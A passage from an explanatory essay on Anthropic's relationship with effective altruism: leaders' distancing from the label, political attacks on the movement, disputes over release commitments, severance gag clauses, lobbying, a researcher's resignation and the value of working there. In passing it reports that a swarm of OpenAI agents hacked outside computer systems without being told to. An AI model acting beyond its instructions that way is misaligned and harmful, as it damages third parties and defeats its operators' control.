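Her remark is defensible if taken literally, because she said she was not *the* expert, and in a family that includes Karnofsky she surely isn't. Being married to an expert does not make someone an expert, and the wedding page shows enthusiasm rather than expertise. The page also dates from more than seven years before the Wired article, so it cannot show what she identified with in 2025. But the remark gives the impression that she had heard of effective altruism and never looked into it much, and the page rules that out. It is fair to call the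 remark misleading, but calling it a lie requires knowing what she meant by "expert", which nobody outside the conversation does.

Some effective altruists objected to anyone using the page. They thought it was unfair to quote a wedding website against someone, and that most people would find it obsessive. One said that candidates had turned down senior jobs in the movement because they did not want strangers picking over their private lives. EA recruits heavily among shy people, so such scrutiny probably does deter some candidates.

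The critics answered that the president of a frontier AI company has far more power than an ordinary colleague, and that the public has a legitimate interest in what she believes about AI and its risks. The wedding website was also not very private, since hundreds of guests read it and anyone could open it. The critics have the stronger argument, mainly because they used the page so narrowly. They compared one sentence on it about effective altruism with another on the same subject that she had chosen to give to a magazine. Searching the page for details of the marriage would be harder to justify.

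"Outdated" was a weaker claim than either side made it sound. She offered it as an impression, and perhaps people around her had stopped using the term. But it was wrong as a description of the movement. Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, was one of Anthropic's trustees when Wired published her remark. In November 2026, after he had left the Trust, he told the news agency AFP that "we're on an up right now" and pointed to attendance at the movement's New York conference in October, in a report that eNCA published.

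### Whether Anthropic owes the movement credit

Some effective altruists worry more about free riding than about honesty. EA provides things that many organisations use and few pay for, such as student groups, conferences, career advice and a pool of people who have thought about AI risk for years. If the beneficiaries never mention what they got, donors will underestimate its value and fund too little of it. Suppose a donor funds a university EA group, and two of its members later do safety research at Anthropic. If neither they nor the company mentions the group, the donor sees no result and may stop funding it, and Anthropic would then lose a source of recruits that it never had to pay for.

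The name "effective altruism" has the same problem. Anyone who quietly drops it avoids a little embarrassment, but when every respectable person drops it, Sam Bankman-Fried is left as the most famous effective altruist, and the name becomes more embarrassing for whoever still uses it.

But Anthropic also gives a good deal back. Its early investors made enormous gains on paper, its founders have promised most of their shares to charity, and its researchers publish work on AI safety that others use. Hiring people from a movement does not obviously take from it if they join because they think the job is the best thing they can do for the world. The employee who criticised the Wired quotations added that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic also comes from people in EA, but still thought that, on balance, the company had gained a lot from the movement and should say so more.

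These replies answer the charge that Anthropic is ungrateful, but they don't help the donor in the example, who needs to know which groups produced the recruits. The donor can't learn that from money given years later to causes the founders choose.

People also argue for keeping the two apart, for the sake of both the company and the movement. A company that declares allegiance to a movement gets drawn into all of its disputes. It also cannot meet the movement's standards, because effective altruists admire charities that close when they find they are not doing enough good, and no company with shareholders can promise to do that. Effective altruists who propose rules for AI companies, meanwhile, will find it harder to get a hearing if officials think of them as closely tied to Anthropic. Those who believe the company is making the danger from AI worse go further and want EA organisations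 to stop inviting it to conferences and advertising its jobs.

All of this is a reason for separating the institutions, with different boards, budgets and spokespeople, but not for being vague about the past. An official who discovers the ties after hearing them played down will trust both sides less than one who knew from the start.

### Why they might want distance

Nobody has produced a statement or internal document in which an Anthropic leader explains the distancing. The pressure on the company's leaders is documented, and anyone who names a motive is inferring it from that pressure.

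FTX is the usual explanation for the distancing. Shultz thinks the Amodeis are "smart" to keep away from EA, because Bankman-Fried made the whole enterprise look like a sham. The timing fits, since Dario Amodei spoke on Hard Fork eight months after FTX collapsed, when its bankruptcy estate still owned a large stake in Anthropic. Many people in Silicon Valley also blame EA for OpenAI's brief removal of Altman in November 2023. That blame is doubtful, since the board accused him of a lack of candour, and one director who voted against him, Adam D'Angelo, has no known tie to the movement. But Anthropic hires and raises money in the same area, so its leaders would notice the blame whether or not it is deserved.

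In September 2026 a memo attacking effective altruism as fringe and cultish began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, report that it was written by a political adviser to Donald Trump who does not work for the White House. According to the memo, EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". It names Dario Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network, mentions his sister and her marriage, and calls these ties "The Anthropic knot". It also lists abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but does not directly connect them to Dario Amodei.

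The memo mixes accurate facts with caricature. The marriage is real, and many effective altruists do count a foreigner's life as equal to a citizen's and worry about shrimp. But Amodei founded none of the movement's institutions, and his known part in building it was as an early donor and adviser. The memo's claim about a pipeline is also partly true. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended the October conference, made a similar point approvingly, telling AFP that without EA's pioneers nobody would take AI risk very seriously today. The pipeline explains less about 2026, when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for slower development after AI agents had hacked outside companies.

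David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, made a related charge, that organisations tied to EA belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher regulation of AI. EA donors do fund a large part of the AI safety field, but the source of the money does not show whether the regulation is a bad idea. The New York Post called EA a "wacky cult", and the Daily Caller, a conservative site, called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel".

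None of this can explain the remarks of 2023 and 2025. Even the Vanity Fair interview was already out when Curi and Caputo broke the story of the memo, so they could cite it. Fear of political attack could explain the interview, since the administration had been fighting Anthropic since February, but not the earlier remarks.

Anthropic has warned investors that its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. In February, Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow the military every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes the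 court fight that followed and counts Amodei's personal reputation among the filing's more striking risks. So by the autumn Anthropic had a documented financial interest in how the public saw him. It is reasonable to guess that this interest shapes how he talks about EA.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as an attempt to get credit for a grand mission while sounding "as much as possible like a normal company". That would fit how Anthropic's leaders talk about EA. But in the same document, Anthropic tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Normal companies do not say this about their products, even though their lawyers tend to list everything that could go wrong.

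The effective altruism label would still be a liability for Anthropic under a friendlier administration. A Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company told Axios that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous". Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic, that Silicon Valley's elite took up the movement because it justified hoarding wealth and power. Scharpf (2026), an economist trained in international development, makes a similar complaint in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, published in Fortune, and points out that effective altruists did not invent cost-effective philanthropy.

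The simplest explanation is that Dario and Daniela Amodei no longer think of themselves as effective altruists and are telling the truth about it. This is compatible with all the other explanations, because people often drift away from a group around the time belonging to it becomes awkward. It explains why they decline the label, but not the phrase "not the expert", which an honest former enthusiast would have no need to say.

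If the denials were meant as protection, they haven't worked very well. The White House memo relied on the same kind of public facts that effective altruists had listed 18 months earlier, despite the denials. A warmer quotation from either Amodei would have added a line to the memo, but hardly one more damaging than the marriage. Robinson has taken the opposite approach for the movement itself. He told AFP that he sees the attacks as a reason to open up, because "people are curious to learn about us now".

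## Is supporting or working at Anthropic good for the world?

Effective altruists have argued about this in public since at least 2023, when a former AI safety researcher who posts as sergia urged readers of the EA Forum to demand answers from Anthropic about joining the AI race. Google had just invested in the company. Most replies were unenthusiastic, but one commenter wanted Anthropic to publish its bylaws and the names of its directors and shareholders. Another thought it was "a pretty hard call" whether the company was good or bad for AI safety, and wished the movement would make that clearer to newcomers.

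It is still a hard call, partly because "supporting Anthropic" can mean four different acts:

- **Safety work there.** Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help design Claude's character.
- **Capabilities work there**, which makes the models more powerful.
- **Investing.** This helps the company only when the company itself is selling the shares. Someone who buys them on the stock market today pays another shareholder.
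- **Endorsing it**, for example by advertising its jobs. This costs almost nothing, but can influence more people than any single hire.

Someone could think that Anthropic does harm overall and, without contradicting themselves, still be glad that its safety researchers are there.

### The case for Anthropic

Amodei gives the company's own version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says the founding idea was that AI would be less dangerous overall with the company than without it. With the claim about staff that recruiters and career advisers usually add, the argument is:

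1. Several companies will build very powerful AI whether or not Anthropic takes part.
2. How dangerous that AI is depends on how carefully they build it.
3. A careful company at the frontier can do safety research that needs frontier models, set standards that rivals copy, and inform governments.
4. These benefits outweigh any speed that the company adds to the race.
5. Talented people who join make the company better at all this.

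**Powerful AI is coming anyway.** A 2025 post on the EA Forum called Anthropic's leading researchers "moderate accelerationists" and argued that they helped create the race they now call inevitable. At OpenAI, Amodei pushed to train GPT-3 on ten thousand chips, when a few dozen still counted as a lot. Four of Anthropic's seven co-founders co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power. Google's executives and Chinese companies held back from spending on that scale until ChatGPT came out.

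That is a serious charge against the founders' work at OpenAI, but a weaker one against Anthropic. GPT-3 was already on sale when they founded Anthropic. They also trained the first Claude in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT, and kept it for research instead of releasing it. The claim that AI was coming anyway was doubtful in 2019 but is close to true now.

Amodei also thinks a pause would have achieved little in those years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares studying the dangers of 2023's models to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, speeding up AI development in the early years sacrificed little safety research. But people could also have used the extra years for laws and public debate, which don't require a powerful model, and Amodei now lists public deliberation among the benefits of more time.

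Karnofsky has a different reason for thinking that Anthropic did no wrong by joining the AI race. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in late 2025, reports that he rejects the popular comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would rather slow down but nobody dares to go first. If Anthropic's rivals want to race, staying out would not have restrained them. The comparison looks better now than it did then, because Altman supported a voluntary slowdown in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), though it is easy to voice support without slowing down.

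Most of the disagreement comes down to whether careful building makes AI much safer. If alignment (getting an AI to reliably do what its makers intend) is moderately hard, a careful company may succeed where a careless one fails. If it is extremely hard, both fail, and the careful company has only made the failure come sooner. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei barely argues for his claim that AI will go well if everyone does their job.

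**A careful company at the frontier can change how its rivals behave.** Karnofsky describes three ways to do this: develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to adopt, attract staff by being responsible so that rivals have to match it, and tell the world what the models can do. To encourage the second, Amodei asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. After Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies.

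The obvious objection is that a strong competitor makes everyone hurry. Amodei concedes that being ahead lets Anthropic do more to raise other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". The research argument doesn't require being ahead, because a company can study dangerous behaviour in a model that roughly matches the best ones available. The reasons to lead are influence and money, which are also the motives most likely to change a company.

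Critics say that Anthropic's revisions to its safety commitments have nearly always made its next step easier. In 2023 it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training, and it later removed this promise without announcing it. In May 2025, a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, it relaxed its standard for protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft by employees. Each change might have a good explanation, but if Anthropic were simply learning, it should sometimes have found that it had promised too little. Its refusal to let the military use its models without limits is evidence on the other side, because that cost it government business.

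Supporters argue that **good staff make Anthropic better**. Critics reply that one more researcher hardly changes what a large company does, and that a respected safety team makes the whole company look responsible and helps it recruit engineers for capabilities work. There is some evidence that staff do have influence. According to a critic's 2025 post, described below, Anthropic softened its opposition to a Californian safety bill because its own employees objected.

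### Did Anthropic promise not to advance the frontier?

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said it outperformed its rivals on most common tests. Several people thought the company had told them it would never release a model more capable than its competitors' models.

Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, understood from Dario Amodei that Anthropic was committed to not advancing the frontier. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, spoke to Amodei in October 2022 and understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research, but release only its second-best ones and wait for a competitor to go first. According to the 2025 post, Nishad Singh of FTX, another early investor, had the same impression as Moskovitz.

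Anthropic said less in public. In March 2023 it wrote that it generally did not publish its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and that it had begun to release Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. Anthropic was describing an aim and a past decision, and made no promise there about later models.

Some employees later said that holding back had never been an explicit commitment, only roughly what the company was trying to do at the time. In the month Anthropic released Claude 3, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher there, wrote that the company had replaced its earlier approach of thinking carefully about each release with one of releasing whatever its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed.

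Nobody has produced a written promise, so "broken commitment" is too strong on the public evidence. But three people, two of them investors, independently left conversations believing that Anthropic had a policy of restraint, so mishearing is an unlikely explanation. Amodei probably made a real policy sound firmer than he meant, or firmer than he was later willing to honour. Either way, people who had given money partly because of that policy deserved to hear that it had changed. The policy that replaced it was also less firm than it sounded, since Anthropic dropped many of the replacement's commitments in February 2026.

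People also disagree about whether releasing Claude 3 did harm. On the EA Forum in 2024, one commenter thought that scoring slightly better than GPT-4 a year later would hardly speed anyone up. Another replied that rivals respond to the appearance of a lead, and that early users found Claude 3 noticeably better. One AI safety researcher has since argued that Anthropic's leaders were either dishonest or badly mistaken about whether they would advance the frontier of AI capabilities, but that it was probably good that they did.

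### The charge that Anthropic is untrustworthy

In late 2025 a long post on the EA Forum and LessWrong, a related discussion site, collected complaints about Anthropic and argued that nobody should trust the company unless its governance changed. It told employees to consider leaving capabilities work or to press for stronger outside control.

The best-documented complaint is that Anthropic asked some departing staff to sign severance agreements promising never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. After the practice became public in July 2024, the co-founder Sam McCandlish said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". Neel Nanda, a researcher who had signed one, replied that his had explicitly forbidden him to mention it, so McCandlish's description was wrong about at least one agreement.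 Anthropic released people from the agreements.

The lobbying charges are more mixed. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and follow them. Anthropic wanted the state to be able to sue only when a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. By the post's count, it got five of its nine requested changes in full and three in part. It then sent the governor a mildly favourable letter but never formally supported the bill. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so the law should punish disasters instead of prescribing methods. That approach is reasonable for most young industries, but it is odd for a company that thinks its product could kill everyone, because people might not survive to enforce the law.

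In 2025 Jack Clark, another co-founder, warned that fines under New York's RAISE Act posed "a real risk to smaller companies". The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, so the warning was misleading at best. Other accusations, such as that Anthropic privately opposed European rules, rest on unnamed sources and are hard for outsiders to check.

The post also questioned whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust could restrain the company. The Trust chooses directors, but the author feared that an unpublished agreement with investors might prevent those directors from dismissing the chief executive. The author found no sign that Reed Hastings, whom the Trust had helped to appoint, cared much about catastrophic risk. Even choosing most of the board may not be enough. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, he returned within days because the staff and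 investors wanted him back.

Some replies accepted many of the facts. The researcher who defended pushing the frontier said that it makes little sense to trust or distrust a company, since it consists of many people who want different things, but also that many Anthropic employees trust its leaders too much. The researcher worried more that the leaders are sincerely less afraid of misaligned AI, and so would be more likely to continue after an ambiguous warning sign. Another commenter thought a coordinated deception was extremely implausible, because Anthropic employs many people who would resign over one. The commenter thought it far more likely that well-meaning leaders hold biased beliefs and describe their own actions too kindly. The post's author agreed that this was closer to the truth.

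Someone deciding whether to take a job at Anthropic would expect the company to act in much the same way under drift as under deceit, but the two call for different remedies. Replacing dishonest leaders would help, but replacing sincere leaders who had drifted would not help much if their successors faced the same investors and rivals, so drift needs checks from outside the company.

### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call to slow down

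Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and left the industry. He had worked on pretraining, the main stage of building a model. After about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and had left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared what would come next, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

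Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, said publicly that Coxon was right about the danger, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at above 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". These statements are unusually candid for a company's staff, and they support the claim that people at the frontier can inform the world. They also badly weaken the premise that careful building will be enough.

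In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) dismisses Coxon's resignation as effective altruist theatre. He points to a scholarship that Coxon reportedly received in 2022 from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, and to career advice urging young effective altruists to change AI companies from within. If Goertzel is right, Coxon was worried about AI before he worked on it, so his alarm is weaker evidence about what he saw inside the company. But it would also mean that he tried working from within and gave up, which is evidence against that advice. Because he worked on pretraining, it is stronger evidence against taking capabilities jobs than against taking safety jobs.

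Four days after the resignation, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. His main reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being told to. He said Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, and he asked governments to require the same of its rivals.

In November Amodei went further. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wanted laws requiring tests and audits, and thought states should be free to go beyond a federal law in most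 areas. In 2025 he had wanted state laws to cover little more than transparency. The complaints about Anthropic's lobbying therefore fit its conduct in 2024 and 2025 better than its present public position, but how its lobbyists treat an actual bill will show whether it acts on that position.

Supporters can say the plan worked, because a company with a safety mission reached the front of the field and used its position to ask everyone to slow down. Critics can answer that Anthropic helped create the fast pace it now wants to slow. Amodei still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", and six weeks is much shorter than the extra year or two that he says could greatly reduce the danger.

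### What one hire might be worth

Suppose an engineer is considering a job at Anthropic that is mostly capabilities work with a little safety research. The figures below are invented. Each expresses a year's good or harm as the donation to a good AI safety charity that would do as much good or cancel as much harm.

| Effect | Full size | Share that would not happen without this hire | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
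| Safety contribution | +$2 million | 20% | +$0.4 million |
| Donations from salary and shares | +$1 million | 80% | +$0.8 million |
| Acceleration | −$5 million | 20% | −$1.0 million |
| **Total** | | | **+$0.2 million** |

The percentages account for what would happen if this engineer declined the job. Somebody nearly as good would take it, so only a fifth of the job's effects are due to the engineer. The same discount has to apply to the good and the harm, but people who say "someone else would do it anyway" about acceleration often forget to apply that argument to their safety research.

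The job's estimated value is slightly positive only because of the donations. If the engineer would have given the same amount while working elsewhere, the total falls to −$0.6 million. The total is also lower for a more talented engineer. If 40% of the job's effects depend on the hire, it is −$0.4 million, because the work itself does more harm than good and a better engineer does more of it.

The acceleration figure matters most because people disagree about it so widely. No plausible change to the safety or donation figures affects the total as much. The total is negative if the acceleration figure is above $6 million. Someone who thinks the race is leading to extinction might put it at $50 million, which gives a total of −$8.8 million, while those who think the world is safer with Anthropic in front would count acceleration as a benefit.

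For a pure safety job, the acceleration figure might be $0.5 million, and the total would be +$1.1 million. Talent would then count as a benefit instead of a harm. The acceleration figure is still not zero because a good safety team makes the company more attractive to customers and recruits.

The movement's main career advisers make a similar distinction. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* warned that some roles risk "substantial harm" and that readers should probably avoid some of them. Its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, whose list of leading companies dates from summer 2024, says that some roles at these companies may be among the best for reducing risks. Critics object more to the organisation's job board than to its advice. The board has described Anthropic to applicants as "an AI safety and research company" without mentioning the disputes about the company's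 record.
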